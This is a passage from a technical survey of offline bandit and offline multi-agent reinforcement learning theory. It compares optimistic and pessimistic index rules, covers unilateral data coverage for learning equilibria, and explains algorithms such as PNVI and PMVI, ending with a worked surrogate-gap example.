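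### A worst case that cannot separate the rules

All these results hold for problems in which the data cover the optimal strategy. Xiao and colleagues instead fixed the number of records n_i of each option and allowed any true means between 0 and 1, with reward noise no more variable than a normal distribution with variance 1. They studied index rules, which choose the option with the largest

x̄_i + α/√n_i

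for some number α. Let b = √(2 log(k/δ)), so that b/√n_i is the Hoeffding bonus for this kind of noise. Setting α = b gives UCB, α = −b gives LCB, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. The measure of performance is the expected loss of the chosen option compared with the best one.

Xiao and colleagues began with a limit on every possible rule, whether or not it is an index rule. Write n_min for the smallest count. There are always problems on which a rule's expected loss is at least a constant times 1/√n_min. To see why, suppose all options but the least-sampled one have the same mean, and the least-sampled option is either better or worse than the others by about 1/√n_min. Its records cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. Whatever a rule does, it will often be wrong in one of them, and each mistake costs about 1/√n_min. If several options have similarly small counts, the best one may hide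 among them, which makes the limit larger. With the counts in increasing order, the full lower bound is

c × max over m of √( max(1, log m) / n_m )

for some constant c.

They then proved that every index rule with α between −b and b comes close to this limit. Its expected loss is at most 12√(log(k/δ)/n_min), where δ is of order 1/√n_min up to logarithms. The proof takes only a few lines. The chosen option has the highest index, so the loss is at most the amount by which the best option's index is too low plus the amount by which the chosen option's index is too high. Each index differs from the true mean by an estimation error of at most b/√n_min and an adjustment of at most b/√n_min, so the loss is at most 4b/√n_min. This holds whether the adjustment is upward or downward, even if the rule uses a different α for each option.

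UCB, LCB and the greedy rule are all minimax optimal for fixed counts, up to a factor of order √log(kn), where n is the total number of records. Xiao and colleagues present this as a challenge to earlier claims that pessimism is the optimal choice.

The theorem is correct but gives little support for optimism. Its bound depends only on the least-sampled option. If one option has a single record, the lower bound is a constant, and since no loss can exceed 1, a random choice is also optimal up to a constant factor. The theorem is also consistent with the advantage that Rashidinejad and colleagues found for LCB, as Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. Rashidinejad and colleagues hold the best option's share of the data fixed, while Xiao and colleagues also allow problems in which the best option has the fewest records.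 No rule can do well on those problems, so they determine the worst case for every rule.

### Which data suit which rule

To find differences, Xiao and colleagues bounded each rule's loss on individual problems. Number the options from best to worst, write Δ_i for the shortfall of option i, and let β_i = b/√n_i be its bonus. The expected loss is at most

LCB: min over i of [ Δ_i + 2β_i ] + δ

UCB: min over i of [ Δ_i + max over j > i of 2β_j ] + δ

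Greedy: min over i of [ Δ_i + β_i + max over j > i of β_j ] + δ

The LCB bound is small when one good option has many records. The UCB bound requires many records of every option worse than some good option, because a bad option with few records has a large bonus and may have the highest optimistic value. The good option itself needs no records. The greedy rule's bound requires many records of both the good option and all the worse ones, and LCB and UCB also do well then.

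Suppose each option is either good or bad, and the collector sampled some options heavily and the rest very little. If the heavily sampled options are all good, LCB picks one of them, while UCB picks a bad option with few records. If the collector sampled every bad option heavily and every good option very little, LCB picks a bad option, while UCB picks an option with few records, which is therefore good.

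Xiao and colleagues also asked how often each situation arises if the collector picks m of the k options at random, samples them heavily, and records each of the others once. As the number of heavy samples grows, the LCB bound is lower than the UCB bound unless the m chosen options are exactly the m worst. Only one possible subset contains exactly the m worst options, so the chance of picking it is one half with two options and m = 1, and 1 in 252 with ten options and m = 5. This calculation compares upper bounds and assumes that the collector chooses at random. The case for LCB would be stronger if the collector tended to choose good options, and weaker if the collector deliberately tested bad ones.

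Because an upper bound can be far above the actual loss, Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. They used 100 options with mean rewards decreasing from 1 in steps of 0.01, added normal noise with variance 1, and averaged 500 runs. LCB lost less than UCB and the greedy rule when the collector chose either the best or the tenth-best option 30% of the time and the others equally often. UCB did best when the collector almost never chose the best option, or any of the ten best, and chose the others equally often.

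In simulations with two options that had 10 and 5 records, or 100 and 10, LCB and UCB each did best on about half of the problems. When a randomly chosen half or quarter of the options had 100 records each, the share of problems on which LCB did best quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew. This agrees with the calculation from the bounds and is the best practical argument for LCB when there are many options and nobody knows how the collector chose among them.

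### No rule is best on every problem

For online bandits, Lai and Robbins gave a lower bound for each problem, and some algorithms match it on every problem. Xiao and colleagues proved that no offline rule can meet a comparable standard. They considered rules whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and set the standard for each problem as the smallest loss any of these rules achieves on it. As the dataset grows, every offline rule exceeds this standard by an arbitrarily large factor on some problem.

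The proof uses two options with normal rewards. Suppose each has 50 records, with true means 1 for option A and 0 for option B. The greedy rule picks the wrong option with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A rule that favours A, picking B only if B's average is ahead by at least 0.14, errs about 50 times less often than the greedy rule. If B is the better option instead, the same rule errs about 30 times more often. A rule that favours B does the reverse. All three rules are minimax optimal up to a constant, so the standard for each problem is at least as strict as the performance of the rule that favours the better option. No single rule can match that performance on both problems. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, to show that no rule has a smaller loss than the greedy rule on the worse of the two problems. Even so, the greedy rule's loss exceeds the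 standard by a factor that grows exponentially with √n_min.

In the example, however, the rules' losses range from about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁻⁶, a difference that hardly matters in practice. The theorem is about ratios of losses, and the losses themselves may all be very small. It rules out a universal standard of optimality, but it doesn't show that a decision-maker must risk a large loss by choosing one rule over another.

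Xiao and colleagues then found a standard that does favour pessimism. They divide a rule's loss by the expected error in estimating the best option's value when told which option is best. This error is small when the best option has many records. For LCB, the ratio is at most a constant times √log n, whatever the counts. For UCB and the greedy rule, it grows faster than √log n on some sequences of datasets.

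This makes precise what the inequality μ_* − μ_L ≤ 2β_* suggested. LCB has a small loss whenever the data are good enough to predict the value of the best option. To achieve this, the standard allows large losses on problems where the best option has few records, which are the problems where UCB can do better. Xiao and colleagues interpret the optimality result of Jin, Yang and Wang similarly, as a worst case with each problem weighted according to the uncertainty about its optimal strategy. They also mention an older justification from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that decision-makers whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, act as if they maximise a worst-case value. This gives such people a reason to be pessimistic, but it doesn't show that pessimism leads to smaller losses.

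### When some interaction remains

Many decision-makers start with a dataset and keep learning as they act. Sentenac and colleagues studied bandits in which the learner starts with a dataset of m records and then plays T rounds. When T = 1, the problem is purely offline, because the learner has no later round in which to use what it learns. They measured regret against the best option and against the data collector, a strategy that chooses options in the same proportions as the dataset. The comparison with the collector matters when a new strategy would replace one already in use.

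At T = 1, UCB and LCB have the same worst-case regret against the best option, about 1/√n_min, in agreement with Xiao and colleagues. As T grows, UCB's regret scales as √(KT), where K is the number of options, while LCB's can grow in proportion to T because LCB may never try the right option if it starts with the wrong one.

LCB does better at first when measured against the data collector. Its highest pessimistic value is at least the average pessimistic value over the dataset, so it can fall short of the collector's average reward by at most twice the average bonus. If nine options have 100 records each and a tenth has one, this shortfall is about 0.1 in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms. UCB's is about 1, because it may pick the option with one record. UCB does at least as well as LCB by both measures if the records are spread evenly over the options, whatever T is, or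 if T is much larger than m.

A learner who doesn't know how long its strategy will be in use cannot simply choose one of the two rules, so Sentenac and colleagues combined them in an algorithm called OTO (offline-to-online). Before playing, the learner sets a benchmark slightly below the pessimistic value of LCB's first choice. In each round, it computes a budget by comparing the pessimistic values of its past and next exploratory choices with this benchmark. Rounds spent on LCB's choice add to the budget, as do future rounds in which the learner could still play it. The learner plays UCB's choice if the budget is positive and LCB's otherwise.

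A parameter α sets how much each LCB round adds to the budget. With α = 0 the algorithm reduces to LCB, and larger values bring it closer to UCB. When T is known, the algorithm's regret against the collector is at most about 1 + α times the bound for LCB. Its regret against the best option is at most about UCB's bound plus a term that is proportional to 1/α and grows logarithmically with T. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments.

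Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, extended the method to problems where the mean reward is a linear function of each option's d known features, so the regret depends on d instead of the number of options. They ran simulations with 100 options, 20 features and 100 offline records of ten inferior options. With 1,000 rounds to play, their algorithm stayed close to LCB. With 8,000 rounds, it moved to exploration and ended with regret similar to UCB's, while LCB's regret kept growing at a constant rate. When the dataset included the best option, LCB did best, with almost no regret. Chandak and colleagues name as a limitation that the guarantee against the data collector depends on the total number of records and not on how well they cover good options.

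The best degree of caution can depend on whether the task changes, as well as on the number of rounds left. In experiments with simulated robots, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares strategies trained on the same data with different degrees of caution. The most cautious strategy avoids states and actions where a learned model of the environment is uncertain. The strategy described as optimistic maximises the reward that the model predicts, with no bonus for uncertainty, so it is greedy in the terms used above. After further training on the original task, the cautious strategy earned the most. When the researchers changed the task's dynamics and rewards, the order reversed. The paper reports the same reversal in four controlled settings.

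Their algorithm, HiP3, keeps a pool of strategies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them during online training with LinUCB, a version of UCB that takes the current state into account. It is therefore optimistic when choosing a strategy, where it can still gather new data, even if the strategy it picks is pessimistic. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert 100, HiP3 averaged 77 on the altered tasks, compared with 59 for the best competitor in the main comparison. On the unaltered tasks, the scores were 89 and 72. A variant with a single strategy scored lower than HiP3 in all twelve altered settings.

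## What the data must cover to learn an equilibrium, 2022 to 2025

A single decision-maker with a fixed dataset can do well if the data contain many records of one good strategy. In January 2022 Cui and Du proved that for zero-sum games, many records of one equilibrium are not enough. An algorithm can fail even when the data contain the equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it except one. They also gave an algorithm that works when no deviation is missing.

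### Two games that differ in one unseen cell

The proof compares two one-round zero-sum games whose payoffs agree in three of the four cells:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| a2 | 0 in Game 1, 1 in Game 2 | 0.75 |

Player 1 picks the row and wants a high payoff, and player 2 picks the column and wants a low one. In Game 1, b1 is better for player 2 than b2 against either row, and player 1's best response to b1 is a1, so the only equilibrium is (a1, b1), with value 0.25. In Game 2, a2 is better for player 1 than a1 against either column, and player 2's best response to a2 is b2, so the only equilibrium is (a2, b2), with value 0.75.

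The dataset has equal numbers of records of (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b2), and none of (a2, b1). The records look the same in both games, so an algorithm must give the same answer in both. Suppose the answer has player 1 play a1 with probability p and player 2 play b1 with probability q.

In Game 1, player 2 could hold player 1 to p/4 by always playing b1, and player 1 could earn 0.5 − q/4 by always playing a1, so the duality gap is at least 0.5 − (p + q)/4. In Game 2, player 1 could earn 0.75 + q/4 by always playing a2, and player 2 could hold player 1 to 0.75 − p/4 by always playing b2, so the gap is at least (p + q)/4. The two bounds add up to 0.5, so for any p and q the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games. More records of the same three cells do not lower this limit. It also applies to an algorithm that picks its answer at random, because the bounds hold on average.

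If both players choose each action half the time, the gap is exactly 0.25 in both games, so no answer has a smaller worst-case gap. Always playing (a2, b1), the cell without records, has the same worst-case gap.

Each game's equilibrium accounts for a third of the records, which would be plenty for a single decision-maker. But to recognise (a1, b1) as an equilibrium, the learner needs the payoff player 1 would get by switching to a2 while player 2 stays at b1. To recognise (a2, b2), it needs the payoff player 2 would get by switching to b1 while player 1 stays at a2. Both are the payoff at (a2, b1), which is missing from the data.

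The example extends to games of any size and to games in which player 2 moves after seeing player 1's action. In Cui and Du's construction with 100 actions per player, the first two rows and columns contain 396 cells, and data that cover 395 of them still leave a gap of at least 0.25 in one of two games.

*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gave a similar pair of games at about the same time. Each player has three actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the data contain only (a2, b2) and (a3, b3), both with payoff 0. In one game (a2, b2) is an equilibrium, and in the other (a3, b3) is. Any answer has a gap of at least 1 in one of the games, which is half the largest possible gap. This example shows that data on the equilibrium alone are not enough to learn it. Cui and Du's example shows that one deviation missing from the data can be enough to prevent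 learning.

### Unilateral coverage and its coefficient

A dataset covers a pair of strategies if, at every step, each cell the pair can reach has positive probability in the data. Cui and Du compared three conditions. Single-strategy coverage means the data cover one equilibrium (μ*, ν*). Unilateral coverage means the data also cover (μ, ν*) and (μ*, ν) for every strategy μ of player 1 and every strategy ν of player 2. Uniform coverage means the data cover every cell.

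The coefficient C measures how good the unilateral coverage is. Write d(s, a, b; μ, ν) for the probability that the players are in state s and choose actions a and b at a given step when they follow μ and ν, and ρ(s, a, b) for the probability of the same cell in the data. For one equilibrium, take the largest value of the two ratios

d(s, a, b; μ*, ν) / ρ(s, a, b) and d(s, a, b; μ, ν*) / ρ(s, a, b)

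over all steps, cells and strategies μ and ν. C is the smallest such value over all equilibria. It is infinite if the data miss some deviation from every equilibrium. It is enough to check deviations that always play a single action in each state, because any other deviation is a mixture of these.

Suppose two players with ten actions each play a one-round game that has an equilibrium in which each player always plays one action. The equilibrium and its unilateral deviations fill one row and one column of the payoff table, or 19 of its 100 cells. C is 19 if the records are spread evenly over these cells and 100 if they are spread evenly over the whole table. For one decision-maker with ten options and evenly spread records, the corresponding coefficient is 10.

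Mixed equilibria need data on more cells than pure ones. In rock-paper-scissors both players use all three actions at equilibrium, so the deviations reach all nine cells, and unilateral coverage is the same as uniform coverage. With evenly spread records C is only 3, because each deviation puts probability 1/3 on each of three cells, while the data puts 1/9 on every cell.

Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is sufficient in the worst case, but particular games can be solved with less coverage. Suppose the data contain only records of player 1's action a1, against every action of player 2, and every recorded payoff is 1, the maximum. Player 1 cannot gain by switching actions and player 2 cannot lower the payoff, so the learner has found an equilibrium without any record of player 1's other actions.

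Researchers still use the condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to learning from partly corrupted human feedback, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts the coefficient to games where players share only some of their information.

### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

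Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration (PNVI), works backwards from the last step, as the self-play algorithms do. Its bonus for a cell with n records at step h is

β = 4H √( log(HSA_1A_2/δ) / max(n, 1) )

Subtracting β from the estimated payoffs gives a lower table and adding it gives an upper table, as in Bai and Jin's self-play algorithm, VI-ULCB. Both tables stay between 0 and the largest possible remaining reward.

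For each state, the algorithm then solves two separate zero-sum games. The first uses the lower table as its payoff matrix and has an equilibrium (μ̂, ν′) with value V_low(s). The second uses the upper table and has an equilibrium (μ′, ν̂) with value V_up(s). PNVI returns μ̂ for player 1 and ν̂ for player 2. The imagined opponents' strategies, ν′ and μ′, appear only in the calculation and the proof. A linear program solves each game, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

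Cui and Du describe both tables as pessimistic, although the upper table has a positive bonus, as in UCB. Player 2 wants a low payoff, so an estimate that is too high makes player 2's position look worse than it is. The bonus would be negative if the game were written in terms of player 2's own rewards. Whether a rule is optimistic therefore depends on both the sign of the bonus and which player chooses a strategy from the table.

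In VI-ULCB, player 1 maximises the upper table and player 2 minimises the lower one, so each player is optimistic and favours cells with few records. PNVI swaps the tables, so each player avoids those cells.

The upper value V_up is also at least as large as what player 1 could earn by best responding to ν̂. Because the game is zero-sum, the same positive bonus makes V_up both a pessimistic estimate of player 2's outcome and an optimistic estimate of what player 1 could earn by deviating.

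### Why the gap is at most the bonuses along deviations

The proof is shortest for one round. Write V(μ, ν) for the true payoff, L(μ, ν) for the average of the lower table and β(μ, ν) for the average bonus when the players use μ and ν. Suppose every bonus covers the error in its cell. Then for every strategy ν of player 2,

V* ≤ V(μ*, ν′)
≤ L(μ*, ν′) + 2β(μ*, ν′)
≤ L(μ̂, ν′) + 2β(μ*, ν′)
≤ L(μ̂, ν) + 2β(μ*, ν′)
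≤ V(μ̂, ν) + 2β(μ*, ν′)

The first line holds because the equilibrium strategy μ* guarantees at least V* against any opponent. The second holds because the lower table is never more than two bonuses below the true payoffs. The third and fourth hold because μ̂ and ν′ are an equilibrium of the lower table, so player 1 cannot raise the payoff there by switching from μ̂ to μ*, and player 2 cannot lower it by switching from ν′ to ν. The last line holds because the lower table never exceeds the true payoffs.

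So μ̂ guarantees player 1 at least V* − 2β(μ*, ν′). The same argument with the upper table shows that ν̂ holds player 1 to at most V* + 2β(μ′, ν*). Together these give

Gap(μ̂, ν̂) ≤ 2β(μ*, ν′) + 2β(μ′, ν*)

In a game with several steps, the average bonus becomes the expected sum of bonuses along the path of play, because errors add up across steps.

For one decision-maker, the LCB rule loses at most twice the bonus of the best option. Here the bound has the same form, but the equilibrium strategy is paired with an opponent's strategy, ν′ or μ′, that the algorithm computes from the data. That strategy can't be known in advance, so the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the other player might do. This condition is called unilateral coverage.

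The coefficient C turns the bound into a rate in N. Of N records of a one-round game, about Nρ(a, b) fall in cell (a, b), and ρ(a, b) is at least d(a, b)/C for every deviation that the bound involves. The bonus is then at most of order √(C/(N d(a, b))), and averaging it over the cells with weights d(a, b) gives √(C/N) times the sum of √d(a, b). Since the probabilities d(a, b) add up to 1, this sum is at most √(A_1A_2). For a Markov game and N recorded plays, the gap of PNVI is at most of order √(CSA_1A_2H⁵/N), up to logarithms. A version with variance-based bonuses replaces H⁵ with H³ once N is large enough. Cui and Du left open whether the product A_1A_2 is necessary.

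### What PNVI does when a deviation is missing

In the two games with one unseen cell, suppose there are so many records of the other three cells that their bonuses are negligible. The unseen payoff is 0 in the lower table and 1 in the upper table, so the lower table is identical to Game 1 and the upper table to Game 2. PNVI takes player 1's strategy, a1, from the equilibrium of Game 1 and player 2's strategy, b2, from the equilibrium of Game 2.

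The resulting pair, (a1, b2), has a gap of 0.5 in both games, because player 1 could earn 0.75 by switching to a2 and player 2 could hold player 1 to 0.25 by switching to b1. Choosing at random would give half that gap. Player 1 guards against an unseen payoff of 0 and player 2 against an unseen payoff of 1, although no game has both. Pessimism is safe for each player separately, but without unilateral coverage it may not give the pair with the smallest worst-case gap.

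Now suppose the true game is Game 1 and the data miss (a2, b2) instead. The upper and lower payoffs for that cell are again 1 and 0. In the lower table player 1 still prefers a1, and in the upper table player 2 still prefers b1, so PNVI returns the exact equilibrium (a1, b1). The data again cover three of the four cells, but reaching the missing cell from (a1, b1) requires both players to deviate.

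The learner can distinguish these situations by computing V_up − V_low at the initial state, which is an upper bound on the gap of PNVI's output, as the certificate was in self-play. Ignoring the small bonuses, the bound is 0.5 when (a2, b1) is missing and 0 when (a2, b2) is missing.

This partly answers an objection in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), which calls unilateral coverage "conceptually circular" because checking it requires knowing the equilibrium in advance. The learner cannot compute C beforehand or use it to decide how much data to collect. But PNVI needs neither C nor the equilibrium as an input, and the learner can use the certificate afterwards to check whether the data were good enough. Some later methods relax the unilateral coverage condition.

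### Linear games and relative uncertainty

Counting records cell by cell is hopeless if there are millions of states. Zhong and colleagues therefore studied games in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features φ(s, a, b) of each cell. Their algorithm, pessimistic minimax value iteration (PMVI), fits the lower and upper payoffs by least squares and then solves two zero-sum games per state, as PNVI does. Its bonus is

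κ √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), with Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the records at that step

where I is the identity matrix and κ is of order dH, up to logarithms. The square root is large when the records say little about the direction of φ. If every cell has a feature of its own, it equals 1/√(1 + n), so the bonus depends on the count as before.

When cells share features, the learner can estimate the payoff of a cell that is missing from the data. Suppose each payoff in the table above were known to be the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. The missing payoff would then be 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.50. In this third game, a2 is better for player 1 against either column, and b1 is better for player 2 against either row, so the equilibrium is (a2, b1), the cell with no records. With n records of each of the other cells, the uncertainty in its estimated payoff is only about √3 times that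 of a cell in the data. Neither Game 1 nor Game 2 has this additive structure, which is why they could mislead the learner.

Zhong and colleagues measure coverage by a quantity they call relative uncertainty. For a given equilibrium, it is the largest expected sum of √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) along the path of play when one player follows the equilibrium and the other may use any strategy. If there are several equilibria, the relative uncertainty is the smallest of their values. The gap of PMVI is at most 4κ times the relative uncertainty.

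In the first of their three-action games, the equilibrium is (a2, b2), and the relative uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n*), where n* is the smallest count among the five cells in row a2 and column b2. Records of the other four cells make no difference, and the algorithm does not need to know in advance which records matter. If the data come from two players who choose uniformly at random, each cell has about a ninth of the records, and the gap still shrinks like one over the square root of the dataset size. The learner can therefore learn much better strategies than the players who produced the data used.

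Zhong and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there are a linear game and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the gap to the relative uncertainty is at least a positive constant, once the dataset is large. This lower bound matches the upper bound apart from κ, and they conclude that low relative uncertainty is necessary and sufficient.

The games behind the lower bound support this conclusion less than they seem to. In them, player 1's first action sets the chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and player 2's actions have no effect. These are single-agent problems, so they show that no algorithm can avoid ordinary uncertainty about the best action. The evidence that data on deviations is needed comes from the small matrix games. The constant also shrinks in proportion to 1/√A as the number of actions A grows.

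### Learning an equilibrium by copying experts

If the records come from experts who play an equilibrium but do not include the rewards, a learner can use behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. It estimates how often each expert chose each action in each state and copies those frequencies. In a one-round game this works with no data on deviations. If the experts always play (a1, b1), the learner can play it too. Because the experts are known to play an equilibrium, the data need not show that neither player would gain by deviating.

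In games with several states, this knowledge is no longer enough. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) distinguished matching the experts' rewards from matching their resistance to deviations. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) adapted an example from that paper in which the learner copies the experts perfectly in every state they visit. A player who deviates can still reach a state the experts never visit, where the learner has no expert data on how to respond, and collect a high reward at every later step. The gain from deviating therefore grows in proportion to the length of the game.

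*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) bounds the error of cloning with a coefficient for the states that deviations reach. It also gives a zero-sum game in which this coefficient is infinite and no method that learns only from the records can find an equilibrium, even with unlimited data. The paper compares this with the results of Cui and Du and of Zhong and colleagues. The coefficient concerns only states, whereas C also concerns the actions players choose in them.

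Covering the best responses to the experts' strategies is not enough to learn an equilibrium, even though a rational opponent of the experts would play nothing else. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game of three states. Play starts in s1, where player 2 chooses whether to go to s2, where both players get 0, or to s3, where they play a version of matching pennies that is worth 1 to player 1 at equilibrium. An expert player 2 goes to s2, so the data contain nothing about s3. A learner who copies player 1 has to guess how to play there, and player 2 can exploit a wrong guess by going to s3. Against the real expert, going to s3 would leave player 2 worse off, which is why Freihaut and colleagues call it irrational.

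The right coefficient, C_max, must therefore account for best responses to every strategy the learner might end up with. It is the largest ratio between how often a state comes up when one player best responds to some strategy while the other follows the expert, and how often that state comes up in the data. Freihaut and colleagues proved that some games require at least on the order of C_max/ε² records for a gap of ε. To see why, suppose the experts reach s3 in one play out of C_max. Telling apart two versions of matching pennies whose values differ by ε takes about 1/ε² visits to s3, and so about C_max/ε² plays. Cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε² records, times factors for the size of the game, so its dependence on ε is the best possible. If C_max is infinite, the gap can be at least (H − 1)/60 however many records there are.

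There are exceptions. If the experts visit every state and the learner matches both the states and the actions exactly, the copy is itself an equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues showed that matching only how often each state occurs is not enough, using a cooperative game in which two joint strategies visit the states equally often but earn very different rewards.

A second exception applies when each expert has a dominant strategy, one that is a best response to anything the others do. Errors in copying the other players then do not change a player's best response, so the learner need not know how the experts would have reacted elsewhere. For m players, Bergerault and colleagues bound the gap by 2mε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average error in copying a player's action probabilities and γ is the discount factor on future rewards.

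Shared features can help here as they do in PMVI. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaced C_max with a feature-based coefficient for linear games. This coefficient is never larger than C_max, and it can be finite even when the experts never visit some states, provided those states have features similar to the ones in the data. It falls to its minimum of 1 when every state and action has the same features, but almost no interesting game can be described that way.

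An optimistic bonus does not solve the problem, because without rewards there are no payoff estimates to add it to. Freihaut and colleagues note that the learner can then neither compute the best response to its own strategy nor bound that response's value from above. They instead assume that the learner can play the game and ask the experts what they would do in any state it reaches.

The MAIL-WARM algorithm keeps one player at the expert's strategy while the other learns to reach each state at each step, and repeats this with the roles reversed. It then applies behavior cloning to the data from these plays, which contain the unilateral deviations that ordinary expert records lack. The number of expert queries grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁸ for the previous method, and does not depend on C_max.

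Freihaut and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal. Cloning from ordinary expert records left a gap that did not shrink with more records. The gap was smaller, but still constant, when the experts mixed several equilibria and so visited more states. MAIL-WARM's gap fell steadily as the number of questions grew.

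## An optimistic bonus on deviations: bounding the equilibrium gap, 2022

PNVI computes the two players' strategies separately and then combines them, which works because the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, separately computed strategies may not form an equilibrium when combined, even if the learner knows every payoff. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both of these outcomes are equilibria, but the drivers collide if the learner takes one driver's strategy from each. The learner therefore has to choose the joint strategy as a whole.

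Zhang and colleagues explain why choosing the joint strategy with the smallest estimated equilibrium gap can fail. A fixed dataset may hold too little information to evaluate the gap of some strategies. A bad joint strategy can then look like an equilibrium because the data contain no record of a profitable deviation from it.

In June 2022 Cui and Du, in their paper on strategy-wise bonuses, replaced the estimate with an upper bound that the learner can always compute. This surrogate gap takes, for each player, the optimistic value of the best response minus the pessimistic value of the candidate strategy, and adds up the differences:

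Surr(π) = Σ_j [ V_up,j(π_−j) − V_low,j(π) ]

Here V_up,j(π_−j) is an upper estimate of what player j could earn by best responding to the others, and V_low,j(π) is a lower estimate of what player j earns when everyone follows π. The algorithm returns the joint strategy with the smallest surrogate gap.

### Computing the two values

Both values come from a backward calculation that starts at the last step. For the pessimistic value, player j follows the candidate π like everyone else:

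Q_low(s, a) = r̂_j(s, a) + average of V_low at the next state

V_low(s) = average of Q_low(s, a) under π − b(s, π)

For the optimistic value, the other players follow π, and player j picks the best action in each state:

Q_up(s, a) = r̂_j(s, a) + average of V_up at the next state + H if the data contain no record of (s, a)

V_up(s) = max over a_j of [ average of Q_up(s, a_j, a_−j) under π_−j + b(s, a_j, π_−j) ]

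The algorithm keeps both state values between 0 and the largest possible remaining reward. With the other players' strategies fixed, player j faces a one-player problem, and the algorithm computes V_up by planning optimistically in that problem.

The bonus b covers the estimation error in the recorded cells. Cui and Du use a strategy-wise bonus, computed once for the whole joint strategy in a state, but the argument works with any bonus that covers the error. The maximum is over single actions only. A mixed strategy cannot do better, because their bonus is convex in player j's own strategy, and a convex function of a mixed strategy is largest at a single action.

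Cells without records have no average to use, so Cui and Du set the estimated reward and transition probabilities there to zero. That makes Q_low zero, the worst possible value. In Q_up they add H, the most a player can earn in the whole game, so a deviation that leads to an unseen cell looks as profitable as possible.

Adding H is more than the proof requires. At step h a player can earn at most H − h + 1 in the rest of the game, so adding that amount would be enough. For example, if a deviation has a 10% chance of reaching an unseen cell at the last step of a ten-step game, that cell can contribute at most 0.1 to the deviation's true value. The formula adds 1, which already brings the state's value up to its cap.

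### Why the smallest surrogate gap is good enough

Let π̂ be the strategy that the algorithm returns and π* a Nash equilibrium. The proof is a chain of three inequalities, which hold whenever the bonuses cover the errors:

Gap_sum(π̂) ≤ Surr(π̂) ≤ Surr(π*) ≤ Σ_j [ W(π′_j, π*_−j) + W(π*) ]

W(π) is the expected sum of interval widths along the path of play under π. The width in a state is twice the bonus, plus H times the probability that the players choose an unseen joint action there. π′_j is player j's best response to π*_−j according to the optimistic values.

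The surrogate gap of any candidate is at least its true gap, because V_up is never too low and V_low is never too high. The backward argument is the same as for the self-play certificate, except at cells without records. For those cells, adding H keeps V_up from being too low, and counting them as zero can only lower V_low.

The middle inequality holds because the algorithm chose π̂ for having the smallest surrogate gap, and π* was among the candidates.

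The last inequality bounds the surrogate gap of the equilibrium π*. V_low underestimates player j's true value at π* by at most W(π*), and V_up overestimates player j's true value at (π′_j, π*_−j) by at most W(π′_j, π*_−j). Since π* is an equilibrium, player j cannot gain by deviating to π′_j, so only the widths remain in the bound.

The learner picks π̂ after looking at the data, so the intervals have to hold for every candidate at once. In a game with several steps, each candidate has its own future values, and the bonus must cover all of them. This adds a factor of √S to the bonus, as it did for Bai and Jin in self-play. Cui and Du avoid this factor in their zero-sum algorithm.

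The bound depends only on uncertainty about the equilibrium and its unilateral deviations. The LCB bound for a single decision-maker includes only the error from underestimating the best option, whereas this one also includes the error from overestimating deviations from the equilibrium. If the data cover those deviations, every width in the bound shrinks as the dataset grows. Cui and Du thus proved that unilateral coverage is sufficient in general-sum games with any number of players, a question that the work on zero-sum games had left open.

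The learner doesn't have to know which equilibrium the data cover, because the chain holds for each of them. It even holds for a joint strategy π that is not an equilibrium, if one adds its own gap to the right-hand side:

Gap_sum(π̂) ≤ min over π of [ Gap_sum(π) + Σ_j ( W(π′_j, π_−j) + W(π) ) ]

If the data describe every exact equilibrium badly but describe some approximate equilibrium well, the result is nearly as good as that approximate equilibrium.

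The optimistic bonus here has the opposite effect from the one in UCB. A large bonus makes a player's deviation look more profitable, but no one ever plays the deviation. Instead, the candidate equilibrium looks less stable, so the learner is less likely to choose it. Optimism about deviations is therefore pessimism about the equilibrium gap, and the learner minimises an upper confidence bound on that gap.

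### A worked example

In an example one-round game, both players always receive the same payoff. The dataset has 960 records of (a1, b1) with an average payoff of 0.6, 240 records each of (a1, b2) and (a2, b1) with an average payoff of 0.3, and none of (a2, b2). With three recorded action pairs and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's point-wise bonus is 0.05 for 960 records and 0.10 for 240.

| Joint action | Records | Pessimistic payoff | Optimistic payoff | Surrogate gap |
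|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 960 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| (a1, b2) | 240 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| (a2, b1) | 240 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| (a2, b2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The first candidate is (a1, b1). Against b1, player 1's optimistic payoff is 0.65 for a1 and 0.40 for a2. The larger payoff minus the candidate's pessimistic payoff is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. Player 2's calculation is the same, so the surrogate gap is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

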